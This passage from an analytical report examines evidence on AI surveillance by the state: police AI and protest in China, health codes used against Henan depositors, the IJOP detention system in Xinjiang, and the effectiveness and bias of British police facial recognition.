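The study measures unrest through news reports and police use of AI through contracts, and both measures are indirect. Police who buy AI may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, so recorded unrest could fall even if actual unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally left local unrest alone in this period, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. A contract could count as AI even if the system never worked or, because the list of AI companies includes Hikvision, if the order was for ordinary cameras. Errors in classifying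 contracts usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are a better reason to doubt the size of the estimate than its direction.

The evidence makes it more likely than not that police AI suppressed some local unrest between 2014 and 2020. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". The paper's title refers to a larger loop, in which companies with police contracts write about 49% more software and become more likely to export, and the state gets better tools in return. But the economists explicitly decline to credit China's political stability mainly to AI, which they call one component of the state's coercive power.

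### Later tests

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, tests the same question with better data on cameras. It uses software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, which show what was installed, and compares the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. In the most heavily watched places, protests were rarer within 200 metres of the cameras, and some may have moved 200 to 400 metres away.

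This agrees with Beraja and colleagues about cameras, using a different count of protests. The result for face recognition is still a correlation based on purchases. Police tend to buy the software after unrest, so cities that have it should have more protests, which makes the finding of fewer protests more impressive. But cities that buy it may differ in other ways. A count of protests also can't confirm the proposed explanation, that police identify organisers and intervene before a protest grows.

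Any effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of breaking rules. Everyday compliance is very different from joining a protest, so this is only a hint that results from a city's first year with face recognition may overstate its later value to police.

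### Health codes

A health code was a green, yellow or red status in a phone app that could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a shop or leave home. Hangzhou introduced one in February 2020, within weeks of the lockdown in Wuhan, and other cities soon followed. The codes spread faster than face recognition cameras, which had taken years to reach the same cities, because the authorities had very little to install. People already owned the phones, and companies such as Alibaba already ran very widely used apps.

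A red health code worked only if someone checked it, so the system needed guards at shops, stations and housing estates. Minxin Pei told the China Media Project, a research group, that lockdowns depended on phone monitoring and "grid management", in which officials divide a neighbourhood into small units and assign a person to watch the families in each and provide them with services. Face recognition and video were not very useful, because people were indoors. Pei also considers the pandemic a limited test of state control, since many people obeyed because they feared falling ill.

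Many health codes were wrong. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes people who received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. The government largely abandoned the system in December 2022, less than three years after it began.

### The bank depositors of Henan

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province blocked their customers' withdrawals. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest outside the banking regulator. Luo (2022) reported in Fortune that some depositors had green health codes when they left home, but the codes turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station.

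Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, of whom 446 were already in the city, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. The others had scanned the city's code from elsewhere. One woman in Qingdao got a red code for Zhengzhou while she was planning her trip. Two epidemic-control officials had decided to assign the red codes and ordered three other people to do it, including the head of the city's stability maintenance department and an employee of its data bureau.

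For a short time, a handful of officials could keep more than a thousand people from protesting, and they did it before a crowd had formed. They had a list of the banks' customers, so they didn't have to predict who might be angry. The authorities never explained how the officials got the list. The officials also relied on an existing network of checkpoints, whose staff had no reason to know that a depositor's red code had nothing to do with Covid.

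The method was also conspicuous. Depositors posted their red codes online, the national press reported it, and codes in Zhengzhou turned green again on 14 June. The authorities punished the five people eight days later. In early July, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), more depositors got red codes, many of which turned green as soon as the depositors called a city hotline. Hundreds of depositors still gathered in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and security men broke up the protest by force.

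### The protests of November 2022

In October 2022 a protester hung banners attacking the "dictator" from Beijing's Sitong Bridge, seven years after the city's police had announced full camera coverage. The following month thousands of people protested against Covid restrictions in cities including Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu and Wuhan, according to Human Rights Watch's *China: Free White Paper Protesters* (2023). Some also denounced the Communist Party. Many held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without writing anything police could object to.

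Police failed to prevent the marches but started finding participants within a day. The Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a man named Zhang who wore a balaclava and goggles to a Beijing protest. He changed his jacket in some bushes to lose the plainclothes officers who seemed to be following him. The police called the next day to say his phone had been in the area, and 20 minutes later three officers were at his door. Another man, Wang, had taken off his mask at one point. Two days after the protest, an officer called him and said face recognition had identified him.

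It is hard to know how often face recognition was decisive in finding protesters. Police also used informants and devices that imitate mobile phone masts to record every phone nearby. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who advised protesters, told AFP in a report carried by Channels TV (2022) that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou seemed to have used very high-tech methods, while police in other cities seemed to have relied on camera footage and face recognition. Beijing's police may have taken locations from phones or from scanned health codes. Most of what protesters know about how police found them comes from the police, who benefit if people think the cameras record everything.

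However police identified people, an officer then had to call or visit each one. Organisers and the most outspoken protesters risked detention, while followers were often let off with a warning after promising not to protest again. Zhang was "terrified" and expected that it would be very hard to bring people out again. The streets emptied, but the government also announced a sweeping relaxation of its Covid rules on 7 December, ten days after the Beijing march. Protesters had got much of what they wanted, so fear alone doesn't explain the quiet that followed.

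Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this gap between preventing and punishing is inherent in the technology. Software is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, and much worse at picking out future protesters from millions of people with no record. They add that real threats are so rare that most of the people flagged would be innocent, the same problem a live camera has when few passers-by are on its watchlist. They go too far in saying that better AI can't change this, because a lower error rate does, as London's live alerts show. But nobody has shown that software can predict who will protest as accurately as it matches faces. A face changes little from year to year, whereas someone who has never protested may decide to join a march on the day.

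Chinese institutions have proposed systems that warn police when a gathering starts to form. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for one such system, software that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports. The patent does not show that the software works, and even a perfect alert would help only if enough officers could arrive in time. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects AI to reduce the Party's dependence on human police, but thinks people will remain inventive and unpredictable, particularly when officials' blunders cause them hardship.

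### Protest since 2022

People in China still protest often. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 acts of dissent that year, 44% more than in 2024. Freedom House, an American organisation, gathers its cases from news reports, civil society groups and social media. Its count fell to 846 in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. The *China Dissent Monitor 2026* attributes much of that drop to a censorship campaign that began in February, after which protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by an estimated 50%. A researcher who compared these counts with police purchases could easily conclude that surveillance had deterred protests that censorship had hidden.

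*Chinese "Dissent" Blossoms Everywhere* (Wu 2026, Newtalk) reports 948 cases of dissent in the third quarter. Workers led 44% of them and homeowners 27%. In October, nine construction workers in the southern city of Shantou climbed onto the roof of a residential block to demand unpaid wages. Face recognition is a weak deterrent to workers claiming unpaid wages, because they need their employer to know who they are.

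## Xinjiang: the most intensive use

Surveillance in most of China works best against people the police already suspect, but in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, the authorities suspected almost everyone. From 2017 they held as many as a million people without trial in camps that the government calls vocational training centres. Officials used a police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to pick out many of the detainees.

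China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract to build the system. The most detailed account of how the system works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the system, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password, so they could read the app's forms and instructions but could not see the central system that sends out the alerts.

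### From data to detention

Some of the platform's data arrives automatically. Checkpoints and cameras, some with face recognition, record where people go, and devices called wifi sniffers collect the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also draws on records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries.

Officials type in much of the rest. The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account, relatives, religion and political status, and links the entries to the person's national identity number. Officials collect this information on the street, in the camps and above all in people's homes. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 cadres (employees of government offices, state companies and public institutions) to visit and monitor residents. Under a further campaign, which began in October 2016, officials must regularly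 stay in Muslim families' homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse.

The platform flags people for behaviour it classes as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, leaving their home district without permission or going "off-grid" by switching off a phone. The app also lists 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams, people back from abroad, people who know welding and how to make explosives, and people who seldom use the front door. It treats 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

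A flag reaches a local official's phone as an "investigative mission". If someone has stayed abroad too long, for instance, the official asks the family the reasons for the trip and records the person's foreign contacts. If the person has returned, the official also searches their phone for banned software. The official then reports whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. Police and other administrators decide whether to detain the person, apparently without involving prosecutors or courts.

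A flag can also restrict people who are not detained, because the platform sends warnings to some checkpoints. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card at a shopping mall in 2019 and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. She remembered only then that she was supposed to avoid scanning her card outside her own police precinct by saying she had forgotten it and acting like a wealthy student from China's Han majority, which depended on guards letting such a person through.

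Checkpoints like this one and the app's own face recognition only compare a face with an identity card, so Xinjiang's authorities could use them before live recognition worked well on busy streets.

### What happened to the people it flagged

The China Cables, secret government documents leaked in 2019, show how often a flag led to detention. They include four bulletins from June 2017 on the daily use of the platform. One bulletin reported that the platform had produced 24,412 names in a week, according to ICIJ, the international consortium of journalists that obtained the documents. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown and places these people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang.

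| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not be reached for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |

Officials soon put about 87% of the people they could reach in a camp or a cell. The investigations led to detention so often that they were hardly a check on the software. The bulletin also shows a limit to the surveillance, since officials could not immediately find almost a quarter of the people on the list. Some had died, and other people were using their identity cards.

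CETC had announced the contract only 15 months earlier. That was very fast for a system with such large effects. Liaobu's police had waited about as long just to accept their cameras. Having the visiting cadres already in place helped.

The Aksu list, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, gives the reasons for individual detentions. A source sent it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and Human Rights Watch (2020) authenticated it partly by showing it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 close relatives. One woman, whom the organisation calls Ms T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered.

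Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about 10% of cases. Even then, they did not allege that anyone had committed or plotted violence, and about four in five of these detainees were held because of something a relative had done. Other detainees had studied the Quran without permission, travelled to another city or repeatedly switched off their phones, and one man had not paid rent on his land. The list contains only detainees, so it can't show how many flagged people stayed free.

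### Police, cadres and money

Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, after running Tibet. The best figures on what followed come from the researcher Adrian Zenz, who compiled them from Chinese job advertisements and budgets. Zenz is a prominent critic of the Chinese government and later joined the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, but his figures rely mostly on the government's own numbers.

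| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security jobs advertised in a year | about 7,700 (average, 2009–2015) | 100,680 (Chen's first 12 months) |
| Security spending in Xinjiang | Rmb30.05 billion (2016) | Rmb57.95 billion (2017) |
| Security spending per resident, Xinjiang | Rmb1,255 (2016) | Rmb2,417 (2017) |
| Security spending per resident, average of all provinces | Rmb672 (2016) | Rmb763 (2017) |

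The job figures come from Zenz (2018), testimony to the US Congress that drew on research with James Leibold. About 86% of the new jobs were for assistant police, a role that required little education. Most of the assistants worked in or around "convenience police stations", small posts every 300 to 500 metres in the centres of cities such as Kashgar and Urumqi. By one estimate, the government had built or renovated 7,300 of these stations by March 2017, each with 6 to 30 staff. The assistants patrolled, ran checkpoints, watched camera feeds and searched phones. In a small sample of recruitment drives in Kashgar, 83% of the recruits were Uyghurs.

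Zenz estimates that Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, more than twice the national rate, assuming that the authorities filled three-quarters of the posts. The estimate excludes the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the cadres who visited homes.

The build-up started well before Chen arrived. China Brief's *China’s Domestic Security Spending* shows that Xinjiang's security budget grew more than fivefold between 2007 and 2016. Riots in Urumqi in 2009, in which nearly 200 people died, prompted the first big increase in police recruitment.

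Much of the extra money in 2017 went on buildings. China Brief's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* finds that the budget items covering nearly all security construction rose by almost Rmb20 billion, out of a total increase of about Rmb28 billion. Spending on prisons doubled. The courts' budget fell and the prosecutors' barely rose, which fits a policy of detaining people without trial.

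### How clever was the software?

Judging by the app, the platform is not very sophisticated. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of it seems to run on simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate if the driver of a car is not its registered owner. The list of 36 types has two entries for abnormal electricity use, and the system itself flags only one of them. The central system may do more than the app reveals, and in 2017 CETC set up a laboratory with the police to study patterns in people's movements and contacts. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the platform used any such methods.

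Simple rules were enough because the authorities didn't need them to be very accurate. Police who have to prove their case in court need software that can tell a terrorist from someone who phones a sister. Xinjiang's officials had orders to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion, so a false alarm did them little harm, while missing a suspect could ruin a career.

The quality of the data also depended on tired officials. One who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that nobody could finish all the checks if they took them seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, officials would visit him, suggest an answer, such as that he had been working in his fields, and enter it in the app. The app scores officials and records their location when they submit a report, which can expose a skipped visit but can't confirm that the villager was really in his fields.

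### Software or manpower

ICIJ's reporting gives the software a central role. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents who examined the leak, told ICIJ that the platform was a "cybernetic brain" that substituted artificial intelligence for human judgement. The strongest evidence for this view is the bulletin showing that officials detained nearly every flagged person they could reach. Another bulletin contained instructions to screen almost 2 million users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, for links to terrorist groups. Officials could not have compiled that list of users through home visits.

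The alternative explanation is that Party leaders decided on mass detention and had the staff to carry it out, while software helped organise the work. *The Spectre of Insecurity* (Leibold, 2019) traces the policy to the leaders' irrational fears of instability and their belief that accommodating ethnic minorities had failed. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said local areas had quotas for arrests. Officials did not need an algorithm to fill them, because they detained drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism.

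The same official said that when the platform was new, labelling somebody suspicious led to custody, but that officials later rarely applied the label, although the platform was still sending them people to check. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the software was not making the decisions and that the number of detentions depended on what superiors wanted and what officials were willing to do.

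The costs support the same conclusion. In 2020 the city of Yinchuan, outside Xinjiang, bought its own version of the platform for Rmb281 million. If Xinjiang's had cost ten times as much, it would have been about 5% of the region's 2017 security budget. But the platform was of little use without cameras and networks, which were expensive. By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 cameras and 1,000 staff to watch them around the clock, which is over 160 cameras per employee, and more once the staff are divided into shifts.

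The second reading fits the evidence better. Chen had introduced convenience police stations in Tibet in 2011, before face recognition was accurate enough for most government uses, and Mao's government had restricted movement and detained people on a huge scale without computers. The software probably helped most by making control more selective. Police under Mao could detain anyone who left their home area, whereas Xinjiang's checkpoints could stop particular people and let others travel to work, which limited the economic damage. Bulk data also exposed private conduct that neighbours might never have noticed, such as a phone call abroad. But most of this was keeping records and searching databases, and artificial intelligence in any stronger sense seems to have played a small part.

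### China's justification and the UN's assessment

The Chinese government says its policies in Xinjiang prevent terrorism. In 2019 its embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and said that trainees' personal freedom was fully guaranteed. It said that Xinjiang had thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016, then none for three years, and credited the government's measures. In a white paper that year, the government said that the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

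Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013 onwards. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, accept that the number of known attacks then fell. The government controls information about violence in the region, so outsiders can't rule out unreported attacks. They also can't separate the platform's effect from the effects of adding tens of thousands of police and interning a large share of the adult population. The Aksu list gives little reason to think that the platform was flagging terrorists.

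The claim about vocational training is much weaker. Xinjiang's spending on vocational education fell in 2017, as the camps were being built. The leaked manual for running them requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes, and sets a minimum stay of one year.

In 2022 the UN human rights office found serious violations that may constitute crimes against humanity, according to the summary in CCP Deconstructed's *Xinjiang IJOP Risk Lists and the Detention Chain*. The office also recorded China's position on terrorism and training. Human Rights Watch's *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) says the repression does amount to crimes against humanity.

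### The system since 2020, and what other provinces copied

The best evidence about the platform still dates from 2016 to 2019. By then its use had spread well beyond policing. Officials used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes and, in Turpan, to choose Uyghurs they considered politically reliable for factory work in other provinces.

More recent records show that investment has continued, but not how often a flag now leads to detention. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that works from public records, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang data centre projects from 2024 and 2025. A second C4ADS study, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), finds the same surveillance architecture in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police are the main buyers in all four, and Hikvision remains a major manufacturer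 of the equipment despite American sanctions.

Surveillance ideas have moved in several directions between Chinese regions. Beijing tested grid management in 2004, long before Xinjiang adopted it. Tibet has its own police platform, which Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* says combines data from existing police systems in a central database. CETC built a version of the IJOP for Yinchuan, in the region with China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how the police there were using it. Regions that use similar designs do not necessarily share data. Xinjiang's app lets officials record that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", an option they would hardly need if the platform could track people in other provinces.

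Other provinces bought similar technology without interning a large part of their population, probably partly because of the cost. If all of China had spent as much per resident on security as Xinjiang did in 2017, the total would have been about Rmb3.4 trillion, nearly three times what the country actually spent. Staffing would also be a problem. Xinjiang advertised about 40 times as many assistant police posts per resident as Guangdong did in the first nine months of 2017. Police officers in Xinjiang who tried to resign were reportedly threatened with being sent to a camp.

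The political motive was also weaker elsewhere. Party leaders saw Uyghur identity and religion as a threat to the country's unity, but had no comparable fear of Guangdong's population. Treating foreign phone calls as suspicious would also have disrupted Guangdong's economy, which depends on exports.

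## Britain: live facial recognition on the street

British police use live facial recognition on a few streets at a time, usually for a few hours, and delete their watchlist afterwards. The people they are looking for make up a tiny share of those who walk past the cameras, whereas the authorities in Xinjiang treated much of the population as suspects. British police also publish how many faces they scan and how many people they arrest, so some of their claims can be checked.

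### From one carnival to 14 police forces

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. NIST's 2015 video tests suggest that the software available in 2016 was barely adequate for the task. At the 2025 carnival, police using the technology arrested 61 people in two days.

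The law also caused a delay. South Wales Police suspended live deployments after the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges*, a 2020 case against the force, and later resumed them. The court found that the force had no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. POST describes this as a ruling against covert use, but High Court judges stressed the missing criteria when they reviewed the case in 2026.

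The national expansion followed the riots of summer 2024, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced wider use of facial recognition. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that the government promised ten vans to seven forces in 2025, and that the Home Office said in January 2026 it would pay for another 40. Fifty vans would be enough to give each of the 43 forces in England and Wales at least one. By March 2026, 13 forces were using live recognition, according to POST, and Statewatch's slightly later list has 14. Some of them don't have their own equipment. Cambridgeshire's police, for example, borrowed vans from Bedfordshire. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use only retrospective searches.

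In mid-May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. It set up cameras in Camden, on a likely route to a "Unite the Kingdom" rally organised by the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson. British police have long filmed demonstrations, and they can search the footage for faces afterwards. Live recognition also lets them stop someone before they reach the rally.

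In June the Met announced that it would put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in the West End and Soho by December. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026), the cameras "will not be permanent in any one location", because officers will move them as crime patterns change. In the pilot on which the plan is based, the cameras ran only when officers were there to respond. Press reports in October, collected in Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), nevertheless described "permanent" cameras for Oxford Street.

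### How a deployment works

The most reliable description of the Met's rules comes from the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Under a policy adopted in September 2024, the Met can use live recognition in three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure
- when intelligence suggests that a particular person it is looking for will be at a location

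Before each deployment, the police must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest, and get approval from senior officers.

Officers draw up the watchlist no more than 24 hours in advance. It includes people wanted by the police or the courts, and people who are free but subject to court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders. The police must normally tell the public that the cameras are in use, unless there is an urgent and serious threat.

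When the software finds no match for a passer-by, it immediately deletes their biometric data and blurs their face on the operator's screen. When it finds a possible match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. If they do, they question the person, check their identity and may make an arrest. Police delete the watchlist after the deployment.

Officers checking a match can fail to notice that it is false. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Brothers often look alike, so this was the kind of false match that reviewers in the Edakoth experiment found hardest to catch.

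Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. The judges found that the policy, unlike the rules in *Bridges*, limited officers' discretion enough to satisfy human rights law. They accepted that live facial recognition could affect freedom of expression and assembly, but considered the required assessment a real safeguard.

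The ruling is narrower than the Met has made it sound. The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology, but Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that the ruling confirmed "the Met is right". The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the court refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy would let the police cover. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the decision was due to go to appeal.

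### Arrests per face and per deployment

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in 203 deployments, which led to 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls.

That comes to 4.7 arrests per deployment and about three for every 10,000 faces. Results vary widely around these averages. Westminster had 34 deployments in 2025, according to police data reported by Campbell-Lange (2026) in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) gives the figures for a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London. British Transport Police, which covers the railways, spent £320,000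 on a separate London trial and made no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| Police operation | Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per deployment | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all London, year to September 2025 | 203 | over 3 million | 962 | 4.7 | about 3,100 |
| Met, Westminster, 2025 | 34 | over 1 million | 147 | 4.3 | about 6,800 |
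| Met, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | over 470,000 | 173 | 7.2 | about 2,700 |
| British Transport Police, London trial | not given | over 500,000 | 0 | 0 | no arrests |

British Transport Police made no arrests in any of its deployments. At the Met's average rate, it would have made about 160. The software produced one false match, so it was running. A shorter watchlist or stations that few wanted people used could explain much of the gap. The force has nevertheless extended the trial to Underground stations, as it announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

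Critics tend to quote arrests per face scanned, which fairly measures how many people the police scan to find one suspect. Arrests per officer-hour would be a much better measure of what the police gain, because officers' time is scarce and scanning another face takes almost no extra effort. The Met says live recognition finds people significantly faster than door-to-door enquiries, but it gives no figure for the staff each deployment needs.

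More than half of the Met's correct alerts did not lead to an arrest, probably mainly because the watchlist includes people who are complying with their court conditions. At the 2026 carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7. Big Brother Watch (2025) took the Met's results as evidence that the police were not mainly finding serious wanted criminals. Checking on sex offenders is useful police work, but because these checks count as correct alerts, the total greatly overstates how many fugitives the cameras find.

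Some arrests seem unlikely without the cameras. One man arrested at the 2025 carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman, and a woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20 years. Police would presumably have found many of the others eventually, so the 962 arrests are the most the cameras could have added.

By January 2026, live facial recognition in Croydon had led to 249 arrests since the start of 2024, and police had charged or cautioned 193 of those people. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) concludes that the cameras failed to identify a criminal in the remaining cases, almost a quarter of the total. That goes too far, because some of those cases may have been unfinished, and police can return someone to prison for breaking the terms of their release without a new charge.

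Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). Even if 40% of the passers-by had been black, at least eight of ten false alerts from an unbiased system would involve black people only about 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes that every passer-by is equally likely to resemble someone on the watchlist, and a list with many black people on it would give black passers-by more chances of a false match. The Met says independent testing shows consistent performance across demographic groups. Ten cases are too few to show whether the software is biased, but they are enough to justify publishing the ethnic make-up of the watchlists.

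### 44 arrests or several hundred?

Statewatch reports that 1.7 million scans in London led to only 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026, or one arrest for every 39,000 faces. If so, the Met's arrest rate per scan had suddenly fallen to less than a tenth of its previous level.

The Met's other figures rule this out. It had made 103 arrests in the Croydon pilot when it reported on the first three months in January, and 173 when the pilot ended in March. So it made about 70 arrests in Croydon alone in early 2026.

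The Met's running total of arrests across London since the start of 2024 also suggests a figure far above 44. The total was more than 1,700 in January, according to the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, and more than 2,100 by 21 April, a rise of roughly 400 in three months. South East Londoner reports that the Met made 1,010 arrests from 3.5 million faces scanned in 2025. At that rate, 1.7 million scans would lead to about 490 arrests.

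The figure of 44 can't be the total for London. It may be a misprint, or it may cover only some deployments or offences.

The Met's arrest totals are too imprecise to measure changes from month to month. *Police expand live facial recognition use across London streets* (Reuters, in Aaj TV, 2026) put the total at around 2,500 in May, which would mean it rose by about 400 in a single month. In June the Met itself gave a total of "more than 2,000", which doesn't strictly contradict the May figure.

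### Did the cameras reduce crime in Croydon?

For the Croydon pilot, the Met fixed cameras to street furniture at the north and south ends of the high street. Operators watched the feeds remotely, and officers waited nearby to make stops. This freed vans to be used elsewhere. The Met says the pilot cut the average time to locate a wanted person by more than half compared with vans.

The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office repeated both figures when it announced new legislation in November.

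A year-on-year fall can't show what the cameras did, because crime might have fallen anyway. The Met would need to compare Croydon with similar town centres that had no live recognition:

Estimated effect of the cameras = change in crime in Croydon − change in crime in similar places

The Met has not published a comparison with crime in those other places. If crime there fell by 8%, the cameras could account for a fall of only about 2.5 percentage points. If it rose by 3%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 13.5 points, and the Met's figure would understate the effect of the pilot.

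Police had already been using facial recognition vans in Croydon the previous year, since about 146 of the 249 arrests there by January 2026 came from outside the pilot. At best, then, the Met's figures compare one way of using live facial recognition with another. The Met also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls without any intervention in places chosen when it is unusually high.

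The cameras also ran for only about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months, judging by the 173 arrests and the rate of one every 35 minutes. Operations took place about once a week, so any deterrent effect would have had to last for days between them. Removing offenders is a more plausible explanation, since 61% of the offences linked to arrests had taken place in Croydon and a few prolific offenders can commit a lot of crime. But police arrested many people for breaching court conditions or for old offences, and those arrests would do little to reduce shoplifting or street violence.

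The pilot may have become less productive. Police made an average of 7.9 arrests per operation in the first 13 and 6.4 in the last 11. They may already have caught some of the people who were easiest to find, or wanted people may have learned to avoid the high street. With so few operations, the drop could also be chance.

Statewatch asked for the full evaluation under freedom of information law, and the Met replied that it would include information on the pilot in an annual report due around October 2026. The arrest figures are good evidence that the cameras help police find people. The evidence that they reduced crime is much weaker, and the Met should not have used that claim to promote the expansion before publishing a proper comparison.

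### Searching stored photographs

Police use retrospective facial recognition searches far more often than live cameras, though live cameras attract most of the publicity. In 2024 police in England and Wales ran nearly 700 retrospective searches a day, while the Met's live systems raised fewer than six alerts a day in the year to September 2025. A retrospective search doesn't require officers to wait beside a van for a suspect to walk past. The number of searches doesn't show how many led to an arrest, since a detective may run several for one suspect and find nothing.

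These searches also have a more serious problem with bias. In 2025, Home Office testing of the algorithm used with the Police National Database found more false matches for black and Asian people, with the highest rate among black women. POST gives a false positive rate of 9.9% for black women at a threshold of 0.8, so roughly one search in ten for a black woman who was not in the database would still return a match.

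That rate is far higher than the 0.0003% the Met reports for live recognition, but the two systems are used for different purposes. A retrospective search produces candidates for an operator to examine, and the danger is that the operator accepts a wrong one. POST links retrospective recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises forces a new retrospective algorithm from 2027 and calls it highly accurate and "without bias". No test can show that bias is exactly zero, so it is more useful to ask how large the remaining differences are at the threshold police will use.

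Police have also searched photographs of people who were never suspects. In 2024 it emerged that forces had run searches on the passport database, which contains images of more than 45 million people. Most adults in Britain have a passport, so routine searches of the database would let police identify almost anyone they had a good photograph of, without buying new cameras. That would give them something close to the identity databases available to Chinese police.

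### Handheld checks

In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and an app searches for that face. South Wales and Gwent police already use the method, mainly to identify people who can't or won't say who they are. In November 2026 the Met announced a six-month trial with 100 officers, according to Privacy International (2026).

The Met's app compares a photograph taken on an officer's phone with about one million custody pictures, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026). Officers must explain why they are taking the photograph but don't need the person's consent. Handheld checks differ from live deployments, where the software scans everybody and officers approach only those it flags. With a phone, the officer chooses whom to check, so even an accurate algorithm doesn't prevent unfair choices.

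Big Brother Watch (2026) found that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of handheld checks in South Wales, more than three times their 7% share of the population. This doesn't prove that officers discriminated, because the people police encounter in the street differ from the population as a whole. But existing disparities in whom police stop would carry over into whom they scan.

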